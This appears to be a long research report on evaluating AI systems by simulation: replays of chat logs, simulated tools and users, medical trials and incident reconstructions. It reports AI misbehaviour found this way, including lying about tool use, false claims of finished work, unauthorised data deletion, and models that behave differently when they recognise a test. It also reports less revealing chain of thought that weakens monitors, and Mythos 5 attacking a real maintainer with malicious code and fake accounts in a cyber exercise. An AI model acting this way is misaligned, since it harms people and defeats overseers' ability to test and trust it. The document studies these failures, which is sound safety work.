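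But improving the simulator also made earlier forecasts harder to check. OpenAI had published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but by the time real data arrived, its methods had changed too much to compare them fairly with the real data. Step five only works if the developer keeps the old measuring procedure and runs it again.

### New misbehaviour and rare misbehaviour

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, when nobody was looking for it. Williams and colleagues later ran their automated audit on a simulated release of the model, and the audit found the behaviour, so it would have revealed it before the real release. A fixed list of tests would probably have missed it, because someone has to think of a failure before writing a test for it. The behaviour arose when the new model answered ordinary requests from old conversations that didn't contain any calculator hacking.

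This is one success with a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers call it limited evidence of the audit's sensitivity. An audit of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kinds of misbehaviour. Assuming that the audit detects anything that appears at least ten times, the researchers conclude that no new kind occurred in more than about three replies per 100,000.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Behaviour that occurs at this rate would appear once on average in a replay of 200,000 messages, and there is a 37% chance that it would not appear at all. If a model helped someone plan an attack once in ten million conversations, a million replays would probably not include any cases. The researchers suggest replaying risky conversations more often and correcting for this afterwards, which is the same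 idea as importance sampling for driverless cars. This would not help with a danger that arises only from abilities the old model lacked, because the old conversations may never call on them. OpenAI therefore continues to use adversarial tests alongside the simulation.

### What the old conversations leave out

What people ask a model to do depends partly on what they think it can do. If a new model is much better at legal work, more people may bring it contracts, and a replay of last month's conversations would then contain too few of them. In the GPT-5.4 study, this kind of change caused less error than the simulator did. Williams and colleagues caution that their result comes from successive versions of similar models and doesn't show that the method would work after a sudden jump in abilities. They also found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week with the same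 model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI's adjustments during those weeks may explain some of this. They recommend replaying the most recent conversations available.

The data also omit some current uses, because the study excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software. A forecast for ChatGPT's ordinary users may be quite wrong for a law firm that routinely uploads documents.

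Replay also doesn't show how the new model behaves over several turns, because each conversation contains the old model's earlier replies and stops before the user can respond to the new one. This could matter for emotional dependence, which may build up over weeks of replies from the same model. The researchers report that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates in preliminary experiments. Longer simulations would also need a program to play the user, which would introduce more errors.

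The grader's mistakes are harder to detect. Suppose five replies in 100,000 contain hate, and the grader finds all of them but also flags one innocent reply in 10,000. It will report about 15 cases per 100,000, two-thirds of them false. If it makes the same mistakes before and after release, the forecast will match the rate measured after release, but both will be three times too high. The comparison in step five therefore tests how well the simulation predicts the grader's output. Only people checking both flagged and unflagged replies can measure the grader's accuracy. Williams and colleagues used graders that OpenAI had already validated, but acknowledge that these graders may be imperfect. The GPT-5.6 system card says that the grader for fabricated facts is known to be less precise.

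### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues tested WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with older OpenAI models, which participants used for free after agreeing to publication. The researchers replayed 100,000 of these conversations through GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts had an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. They also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, and were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

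*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extends the test to five OpenAI models. Replaying WildChat conversations reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to its rate in real use. But across the predictions, 95% fell only within a factor of about 11 of the real rates. That is precise enough to tell very common misbehaviour from very rare misbehaviour, but not for most decisions about a particular release.

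The predictions were worst for the six categories most closely tied to tools and long tasks, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large in these categories as in the others. They also report an average error factor of only 3.6 across all misaligned behaviour, so the two figures must use different kinds of average. Even so, WildChat is clearly a poor guide to tool use and long tasks. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages, and 3% consist of a single greeting.

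Outsiders usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error factor for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but it roughly tripled the error for concealed uncertainty, which is hard to detect without the chain of thought.

Public conversations allow researchers to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four developers and had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had published results from Petri, Anthropic's auditing tool, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. This is surprising, because Petri uses invented scenarios designed to provoke serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that everyday behaviour may predict conduct in dangerous situations, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect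 everyday faults. They don't know which explanation is right, and they warn that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models.

### Imitating an agent's tools

Conversations are much harder to replay when the model works as an agent, using software tools to carry out a task. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands, each depending on files and services that have changed since the original conversation. Running an untested model on the live systems could cause the damage that the simulation is meant to predict.

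Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model imitate the tools by writing a plausible response to each command the agent ran. They gave this model the original conversation, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and responses, and read-only access to network services. It could also run some commands on the copied code and return the actual results.

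They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. They showed a judge based on GPT-5.4 the start of a task and two endings, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. They also used the imitated tools to replay GPT-5.4's own work, and the rates of misaligned behaviour were close to the real ones.

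The sample included only tasks for which OpenAI could recover the complete code, which probably made imitation easier. The researchers had also spent eight rounds improving the imitator and the judge against each other. In the tests for GPT-5.6's release, which used that model as a stronger judge, the simulated endings won 42% of the time. A realistic ending can also be wrong. If the imitator reports that a file was deleted when the real system would have refused, the judge may not notice, but the agent's next step will be different.

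Some evidence suggests that the forecasts work anyway. The simulation for GPT-5.6 predicted that it would take seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5 did. When OpenAI monitored its employees' real use of GPT-5.6, it saw increases of similar size. However, some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of GPT-5.6 itself, which made the forecast easier than one based entirely on the old model's work.

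### When the model recognizes the test

A driverless taxi's software won't detect that a street is simulated and drive more carefully as a result, but a language model may behave better when it detects a test. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, can make a simulation misleading even when every other detail is right. If the model behaves well only because it recognizes the test, the test misses a failure, and more tests with the same clues will miss it again. A model may also cause a false alarm by acting carelessly because it treats the situation as having no real stakes.

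Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that models' awareness of being tested has already influenced the results of alignment evaluations, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. Schoen works at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and Nitishinskaya works at OpenAI.

Replayed conversations should contain fewer clues that the model is being tested, because real people wrote the messages. Williams and colleagues checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways. A separate copy of the model read each transcript and classified it as real use or a test. One monitor searched the chain of thought for statements about being tested for alignment, and another searched it for metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the work.

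| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Ordinary evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript classified as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% in alignment tests, 0% in ability tests |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 0.8–76% |

Exam-style questions or requests for a file called "solution.py" made the ordinary evaluations recognizable as tests. The real conversations the model mistook for tests often came from people trying out its abilities or asking for help with school assignments. By the first measure, the model could not tell replayed conversations from real ones at all.

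That result is for chat with a model from December 2025, and it looks less secure for newer agents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September, describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with simulated tools. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original work. A mixture of models did the original work, so some of the difference may be due to Astra itself rather than flaws in the simulation. Comparing the replay with Astra's own live work would show how much. OpenAI reports almost identical rates of metagaming in simulated and real use.

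In the same replay, Astra took 34 seriously misaligned actions and GPT-5.6 took 73, a 53% reduction that is too large to be chance. To check whether Astra did better because it recognized that it was being tested, OpenAI excluded every task in which either model's reasoning showed signs of recognizing a test. The reduction in the remaining tasks was 57%. This makes it unlikely that Astra did better only because of awareness it expressed in its reasoning, but the check can't rule out the effect of awareness it didn't express.

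Apollo Research was more cautious about its own tests of Astra, which used invented scenarios. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 had done so in 36 of 100. But across Apollo's tests, Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41% of samples, and in 51% at the highest reasoning setting. Given this awareness of being evaluated and only three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment. The UK government's AI Security Institute also found that Astra often considered whether its simulated surroundings were real, and could not yet say how much this affected Astra's actions.

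All these measures detect awareness only if the model writes it down in its reasoning, and Astra writes down less than earlier models. OpenAI found that Astra's chain of thought was often shorter and left out evidence that a monitor would need. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, points out that Astra's true rate of awareness may therefore be higher than the measured rate. It also quotes Tomek Korbak, who worked on Deployment Simulation, as "deeply worried" by the trend.

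The same change affects the count of misaligned actions, because OpenAI's graders judge them partly from the chain of thought. Some of Astra's 53% reduction could come from reasoning that reveals less. This is more of a concern for subtle deception than for highly destructive actions. OpenAI expects a monitor to catch highly destructive actions, such as deleting someone's data, from the commands alone, but a lie and an honest mistake can look the same from the outside.

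## Trials with people, and whether simulated users predict them

OpenAI's replays of old conversations stop after one reply, but many systems work over a longer exchange. A chatbot that gives medical advice helps only if the patient describes the symptoms, understands the reply and acts on it, so a simulator has to imitate the patient as well as the illness. Developers usually have a second language model play the user.

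### A trial of medical advice

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) compared simulated patients with real people. They recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding on the brain, and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action. They chose from a five-step scale that ran from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the conditions a patient should consider.

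Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions behind that choice. The researchers randomly assigned people to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any source they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. They collected 600 responses from each of the four groups and also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

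| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using one of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

On average, the models alone named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who used them chose the right course of action about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition (95% interval 1.45 to 2.13).

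This controlled trial had real users and chatbots but invented illnesses. It was closer to real-world deployment than an exam-style benchmark is, but it didn't reproduce the conditions of a clinic. The participants earned £2.25 each, weren't in pain and had no reason to be frightened. If a chatbot asked where it hurt, they could only look for the answer in the written scenario. The models are also old by late 2026, so these percentages don't describe current chatbots. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether people using them will do better too.

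### Where the correct answers were lost

The models' replies included a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of their conversations with participants. Averaged over the three models, about 26 percentage points of the loss therefore occurred because the replies included no relevant condition, and at least another 34 because participants were given one but left it out of their final answer.

Incomplete descriptions explain part of the earlier loss. The researchers read 30 transcripts and found that 16 users gave only partial information in their first message. Seven of them mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the chatbot where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

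The models also reacted strongly to small differences in wording. Two participants who described the brain-bleed scenario to GPT-4o both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. One added that the headache had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly recommended emergency care. It advised the other participant to lie down in a dark room.

People had trouble recognizing the right condition even when a model suggested it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct, so people chose among the suggestions only slightly better than chance. Listing fewer conditions also lowered their chance of being scored correct, because an answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list.

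Doctors can also fail to benefit from a capable model. The supplementary tables of *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, include three randomized studies of doctors working on written cases. The last column below is the share of the model's advantage that the doctors gained by using it.

| Task and model | Doctors alone | Doctors with the model | Model alone | Share gained |
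|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% | 11% |
| Managing treatment, GPT-4 | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | 91% |
| Difficult diagnoses, PaLM 2 | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | 50% |

The two GPT-4 studies used only six and five cases, so their shares are imprecise. Still, the range is wide enough that a developer can't estimate how well people will do with a model by lowering the score it gets on its own by a standard amount.

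### Replacing the participants with simulated patients

Bean and colleagues then repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in place of people. They adapted a prompt from earlier medical research to instruct the simulated patient to use lay language, keep messages fairly short and invent no symptoms. The simulated patient read the scenario, consulted one of the three chatbots and answered the same two questions. They ran each scenario ten times with each chatbot, for a total of 300 conversations.

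The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%, both well above the human results. Their answers also varied far less than people's did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and chatbot, they chose the right course of action in all ten runs or in none, so running a simulated patient ten times is more like asking one person ten times than asking ten people.

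A simulator that overstates success could still be useful if it showed which scenarios are hardest. To test this, the researchers fitted a straight line to the human and simulated scores for each scenario. A slope of 1 would mean that where simulated patients scored ten points higher, people also scored ten points higher. For the course of action, the slopes were 0.33 for GPT-4o, 0.31 for Llama 3 and 0.20 for Command R+. For naming conditions, they were −0.01, −0.17 and −0.01.

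The slopes for the course of action may make the simulator look worse than it is. Suppose people succeed 30% of the time on five scenarios and 60% on the other five, while simulated patients always fail on the first group and always succeed on the second. The slope would be only 0.3, even though the simulator separated the hard scenarios from the easy ones perfectly. The slopes for naming conditions are harder to explain this way, because they show no relationship. But each line is fitted to only ten scenarios, and the margins of error for these three slopes run from 0.29 to 0.51, so a weak relationship could exist.

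Exam questions were no better at predicting how people would do with the models' help. The researchers picked 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The models' scores on these questions were largely unrelated to the scores of people using the models, and in several cases a model scored above 80% while the people using it scored below 20%.

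This experiment tested one simulator with one prompt, and a better simulator might match people's behavior more closely. It also matters which people a simulator is checked against. *Do LLMs Triage Like Clinicians?* (2025) chose its patient simulator by comparing several with three physicians who played patients. Physicians know which symptoms matter, so they are unlikely to leave out the location of a pain, as the participant with gallstones did.

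### A simulated success without a patient

Microsoft's MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which several AI agents challenge each other's conclusions, had a much more impressive result in simulation. *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) reports the main figures from the study, which *Science* published in October. The system used OpenAI's GPT-5 and worked through 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 325 records of emergency patients. It started with limited information, then asked questions and ordered tests before making a diagnosis.

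| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist doctors |
|---|---|---|
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Emergency department | 80.3% | 46.8% |

The doctors could consult reference materials; doctors without them scored 22% on the complex cases. *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026) reports that the system's tests would have cost an estimated one-third to one-half as much as the doctors' tests.

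Another AI agent took the patient's place and answered questions from the existing record. It did not forget symptoms, misunderstand questions or play down pain. The result is therefore comparable to the 94.9% that the models in the Oxford-led trial scored alone. It is strong evidence that MAI-DxO can work out a diagnosis from well-documented facts, but it doesn't show whether the system could get those facts from a sick person.

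Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) describes other limits. The emergency records all came from admitted patients with an identifiable complaint and a final diagnosis, so they can't show how often the system would suspect a serious illness in someone who only needed to go home. When a record didn't contain an answer, the agent supplying the information could generate one. Clinicians also rechecked 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13.

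Microsoft plans a prospective study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to the system directly.

### From actors to a working clinic

Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess tested an OpenAI model on the records of patients the emergency department had already treated, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) reports. In 76 real cases, the model gave an exact or close diagnosis at triage 67.1% of the time, compared with 55.3% for doctors, according to the tables in *Nature Medicine*. The test was a form of log replay, because the cases were real but the model received only what staff had written down, and its answers didn't affect anyone's care.

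In a silent trial, the medical equivalent of silent running, the system assesses patients as they arrive, but staff and patients don't see its output. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) combined a silent trial with open use. It tested Google's AMIE, a chatbot that interviews patients, at a primary care clinic in Boston between April and November 2025.

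The study worked as follows:

1. 100 adults with urgent-care appointments chatted with AMIE up to five days beforehand. A doctor watched each chat live and could stop it.
2. AMIE asked about symptoms and gave the patient a list of possible diagnoses. It also wrote a management plan (further tests, treatment and follow-up), which the researchers hid from patients and clinicians.
3. The patient's clinician received the transcript and a summary before the appointment.
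4. Eight weeks later, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output used the patient's records to decide on the final diagnosis.
5. Other doctors rated AMIE's plans and the clinicians' plans without knowing which were which.

The supervising doctors never had to stop a chat, though they stepped in with a remark three times, once to correct AMIE's claim that a past operation was still to come. By the rule of three, the absence of stops gives an upper limit of about 3% on how often one would be necessary. That limit applies only to similar patients, because the study excluded pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone without a computer, and clinic staff had already screened out emergencies.

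AMIE had earlier done very well in simulated consultations with trained actors as patients. The table shows those results, from the *Nature Medicine* comment, alongside results for the 98 patients in the clinic study who also attended their appointments.

| Measure | With actors | In the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis ranked first | AMIE 78%, doctors 66% | AMIE 56% |
| Correct diagnosis in the top three | AMIE 90%, doctors 76% | AMIE 75% |
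| Management plan appropriate | AMIE 95%, doctors 72% | no significant difference |

As the simulated consultations suggested, AMIE could interview real patients and usually listed the correct diagnosis. But the simulations overstated its accuracy and its advantage over doctors. In the clinic, raters found no significant difference in quality between AMIE's lists of diagnoses and the clinicians', and judged the clinicians' plans more practical and more cost-effective. The comparison between the simulations and the clinic is rough because the cases differed and the clinic version of AMIE used a newer model. The clinicians also had AMIE's notes and their own appointment with the patient, whereas the doctors in the earlier studies had to question actors through an unfamiliar text chat.

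Hiding AMIE's management plans from the clinicians had a scientific benefit as well as a safety one, because the plans couldn't influence the clinicians' own decisions. The clinicians did see AMIE's list of diagnoses, and in 57% of the surveys from those who had read the material, they thought it had definitely or probably changed what they did. In 52 of the 98 cases, the final diagnosis rested on a clinician's judgement without a confirming test, so AMIE's suggestions may have influenced some of the diagnoses that the researchers later scored it against.

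Working clinics have also revealed two problems that have little to do with diagnosis and that wouldn't show up with a simulated doctor who reads every message. In 16 of 60 surveys, clinicians reported that they hadn't had a chance to read AMIE's material before the appointment. The other problem arose with an early AI assistant for clinicians at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes some improvements in care, but Penda still had to find a way for the assistant to step in at important moments without wearing staff out with alerts.

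### Simulated customers

Researchers have compared simulated and real users most directly in customer service, using the τ-bench benchmark. An AI agent handles requests such as returning an order or changing a flight, and a program checks whether the company's database ends up in the correct state. A language model normally plays the customer.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same agent throughout. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models playing the customer than with people.

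The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give all the relevant details at once, and they complained less than people did when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite by the researchers' word count, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29% of people's. More capable models were not reliably better at imitating customers, and four models that other researchers had trained to imitate users did no better.

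The automatic check was also a source of error. People judged that 70.6% of the conversations it marked as failures had succeeded, and that a third of those it marked as successes had failed or only partly succeeded. Even a perfect simulated customer would not fix this, because the problem is in how the benchmark defines success.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, examined whether simulated customers get individual levels of difficulty right. They chose 18 retail tasks, three at each of six success rates in simulation: 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%. People in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria then attempted them with the same agent. For difficulty level i, let s be the success rate with simulated users, h the rate with people and w the share of human attempts at that level. Then

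calibration error = Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

The average success rate was 50% in simulation, by design, and 45.2% with American participants. These averages were close because errors in opposite directions cancelled out, but the calibration error was 15.1 percentage points. People succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks that always failed in simulation, and 39% of the time on tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%.

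Some of this error would appear even with a perfect simulator. The researchers sorted the tasks by only five simulated runs each, and if the agent failed all five partly through bad luck, it should do better on the next attempt. This effect can't explain why the error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English but 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. The agent also succeeded less often with the second group (39.4% against 50.6%). Using a different model to play the customer changed the agent's score by up to nine points on the full set of retail tasks.

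The simulated conversations also failed for different reasons than the conversations with people. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failures from each group and attributed 49% of the simulated ones to the agent alone, compared with 24% of those with people. A team that relied on the simulation might spend its time fixing the agent's execution when the larger problem was customers who misunderstood or left something out.

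### Giving the simulator a personality

Simulated users can predict real ratings better when their instructions are more detailed. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people used nine models for maths tutoring or for writing documents. They had GPT-4o imitate these users, and compared the ratings each model received in the real and simulated conversations. With basic instructions, the rank correlation was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of the user, such as how long their messages were and how they gave feedback, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70.

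This is the best result for simulated users in these studies, but the simulator had information that a developer wouldn't have before release, because the researchers extracted each profile from the real user's own conversation. Weak systems also raise the correlations, as in the robot experiments. In the writing task, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except two small Phi-3 models, which are easy to tell apart from the rest.

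Attempts to correct simulators through instructions alone have had mixed results. Seshadri and colleagues reduced the error for some groups by telling simulated customers to be less polite. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt based on their own findings and tried it on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but it resembled people less overall, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

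### When a simulated user is informative

Simulated users are most useful for finding faults and for comparing systems that differ a lot. If an agent cancels the wrong order for a clear and patient simulated customer, its developers should investigate the error, although people sometimes succeed where simulated users always fail. Success with a simulated user is weaker evidence, because real users are often less clear and less patient.

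To support a claim about how often people will succeed, developers need to check it with people who resemble the intended users. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks, and reporting whether the systems rank in the same order. They also want developers to improve a simulator with one set of human conversations and test it with another.

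Such checks are affordable when failures are common. Estimating a success rate to within five percentage points takes about 400 conversations. Dou and colleagues paid around $6 per human conversation, so 400 would cost about $2,400. Participants' fees in the medical advice trial totalled roughly £2,900.

Rare harms are much more expensive to measure. By the rule of three, showing that a chatbot gives dangerous advice in no more than one conversation in 10,000 would take about 30,000 conversations with people, none of them containing such advice, and would cost around $180,000. Simulated conversations cost Dou and colleagues only about ten cents each. But if a chatbot gives dangerous advice only when patients don't mention that their headache came on suddenly, a simulated patient who always mentions it will never trigger that advice.

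## Incidents in operation and their reconstruction in simulation

Some failures are too rare to appear in any affordable trial, so developers learn about them from incidents in operation. A single incident proves that a failure is possible and that earlier testing did not prevent it, but it can't establish how often the failure happens. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reports that when OpenAI published six cases of misbehaviour by its models, it warned readers not to treat them as a guide to how often such misbehaviour occurs.

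Most incident reports, like the crash reports that companies send to NHTSA, leave out the distance or number of runs needed to calculate a rate. Even when that figure is available, a single event is weak evidence of the true rate. If a taxi fleet has one crash of a certain kind in ten million trips, the 95% interval for the rate extends from about one in 400 million trips to one in 1.8 million.

### Rebuilding an incident

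An incident does leave a detailed record, which engineers can use to reconstruct it in simulation:

1. They collect the system's logs, along with any video and witness statements.
2. They build a simulated copy of the situation and run the original system in it. If the system behaves differently from how it did in reality, the copy is missing something important.
3. They change one factor, such as the car's speed, and run the case again.
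4. They replace the system with another one, such as newer software or a model of a human driver, and compare the results.

The changed runs are counterfactuals, estimates of what would have happened under other conditions. Nobody can confirm them directly, because the event can't be repeated in reality. As with any simulator built from recordings, a good match in step two doesn't guarantee that the changed runs are accurate.

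Driving software tends to do the same thing each time in the same reconstruction, as Waymo found with the fatal crashes in Chandler. A language model may act differently each time, so researchers have to run every version many times.

### The child in Santa Monica

On 23 January 2026, a Waymo taxi with nobody on board hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from the National Transportation Safety Board, uses video to describe the crash. The taxi was driving at 17 mph in a 25-mph school zone, in daylight and on a dry road. Five cars were queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last car and crossed quickly between it and the SUV in front, into the taxi's path. She reported minor injuries and didn't need an ambulance.

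Waymo said the taxi was moving at under 6 mph when it hit the girl (quoted in Education Week, 2026). It added that, according to its peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The model is presumably NIEON, which Waymo also used for the Chandler crashes.

Basic physics shows how much this comparison depends on reaction time. For a car that brakes steadily,

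(impact speed)² = (starting speed)² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance

If the taxi braked hard, at 7 metres per second squared, it needed about 3.6 metres to slow from 17 to 6 mph. A driver who braked equally hard but started 0.3 seconds later would have had only about 1.3 metres to brake, and would have hit the girl at 14 mph. A difference of 0.3 seconds in reaction time would therefore explain Waymo's whole estimate. Drivers' reaction times vary by more than that, which a single figure for the attentive driver doesn't show.

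The estimate also depends on the starting speed. The table applies the same formula to other starting speeds and shows how fast the car would be going when it reached the girl, assuming she is still in its path.

| Speed before braking | Brakes at the same spot as the taxi | Brakes 0.3 seconds after that spot |
|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 19 mph | 25 mph |
| 17 mph | 6 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | stops in time | 11 mph |
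| 12 mph | stops in time | 2 mph |

By these rough figures, a slightly slower taxi might have avoided the crash, and a human approaching at 12 mph would have done better than the taxi despite reacting more slowly. A driver at the legal limit would have done far worse than either. As in the Chandler comparison, Waymo's estimate assumes the human driver was travelling at the taxi's speed, so it can't show whether a careful person who saw a line of parents dropping off children would have driven that fast.

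Federal investigators are examining that earlier part of the drive. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the notice that opened the regulator's investigation, lists other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. The agency is investigating whether the taxi used appropriate caution near a school at drop-off time, including by keeping to the speed limits, and how it responded after the impact. According to the NTSB, the crash happened about 40 feet beyond the end of a 15-mph zone, a distance the taxi would cover in 1.6 seconds at 17 mph. The board had not determined a probable cause when it published its preliminary report in March.

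Small details of the scene could also change the result of a reconstruction. NHTSA's notice describes a child running out from behind a double-parked SUV, but the NTSB describes an SUV in a queue of traffic. The girl came from the taxi's left and was near its right headlight when it hit her, so she had crossed most of its path. If the taxi had arrived a few tenths of a second later, she might have been out of its path.

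KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* notes that this was the second time a Waymo car had made contact with a child, according to federal records.

### School buses

US drivers generally have to stop when a school bus is letting children on or off with its red lights flashing. *Waymo robotaxi hits a child near a school, causing minor injuries* (Hawkins) reports that Waymo was already under investigation because its taxis had illegally passed such buses. Unlike the Santa Monica crash, these cases can be judged without a model of a human driver, because the law is clear and the taxis broke it.

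Waymo updated its software in November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December. The school district in Austin, Texas, had counted 19 violations by early December, five of them after Waymo said it had made changes. The district reported more in January. Education Week reports that one district urged its bus drivers to take extra care when they see a Waymo near a stop.

If Waymo tested the update in simulation before releasing it, each later violation of the same kind was a failure that the simulation had missed. Field data can also make a fix look successful too early. Suppose the taxis had illegally passed one in 50 stopped buses before an update. Even if the update did nothing, they would have a 67% chance of handling the next 20 buses correctly. It would take about 150 consecutive encounters without a violation to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate had fallen.

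### A security exercise that reached a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the hacking abilities of new AI models in cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one such exercise that the institute ran in July 2026 with the developers' safeguards against misuse switched off. The exercise also had live internet access, so anything a model did on the internet happened outside the simulation.

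In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm. Mythos 5 had described the people it targeted as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise.

AISI ran the challenge 122 times with seven models and found unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in ten runs. Nine of these were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 (21%), and the other involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 95% interval for Mythos 5 would be about 11% to 35% if the runs were independent, but one agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that the task had no legitimate solution. AISI concludes that the behaviour was "possible, sustained,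 and new", and that it can't yet tell how likely the behaviour is in other settings.

Anthropic reports a similar problem in separate tests, where it told a model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The danger was that the model would mistake the real world for a simulation and behave worse, which is the reverse of the usual worry about evaluation awareness.

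### Replaying the attack

AISI's researchers rebuilt the case to find out what information would have made Mythos 5 stop (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On a long task, a model periodically condenses its work into a summary and continues from it. The researchers produced a summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code, edited it, and let the model carry on for up to 50 turns. Another language model imitated the responses to Mythos 5's commands, so nothing Mythos 5 did could reach the internet.

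The researchers added up to 16 clarifications to the summary, such as evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise, and ran each version 25 times. The clarifications did not lower the attack rate, and with all 16 in place Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. "Continuing" includes preparing an attack as well as carrying one out. By the rule of three, the model's true rate of continuing under those conditions was at least about 88%.

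The clarifications did change Mythos 5's answers when the researchers paused the task and asked it about the target. With about four clarifications, it was more likely than not to answer that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. So the model could draw the right conclusion from the summary, but didn't act on it.

An explicit instruction worked much better. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" to the 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 attacked in 3 of 25 runs (12%). They also tested the clarifications without the instruction, which showed that the instruction caused the drop. The remaining attacks are still worrying, although developers would normally put such a rule in the original instructions and not in a summary.

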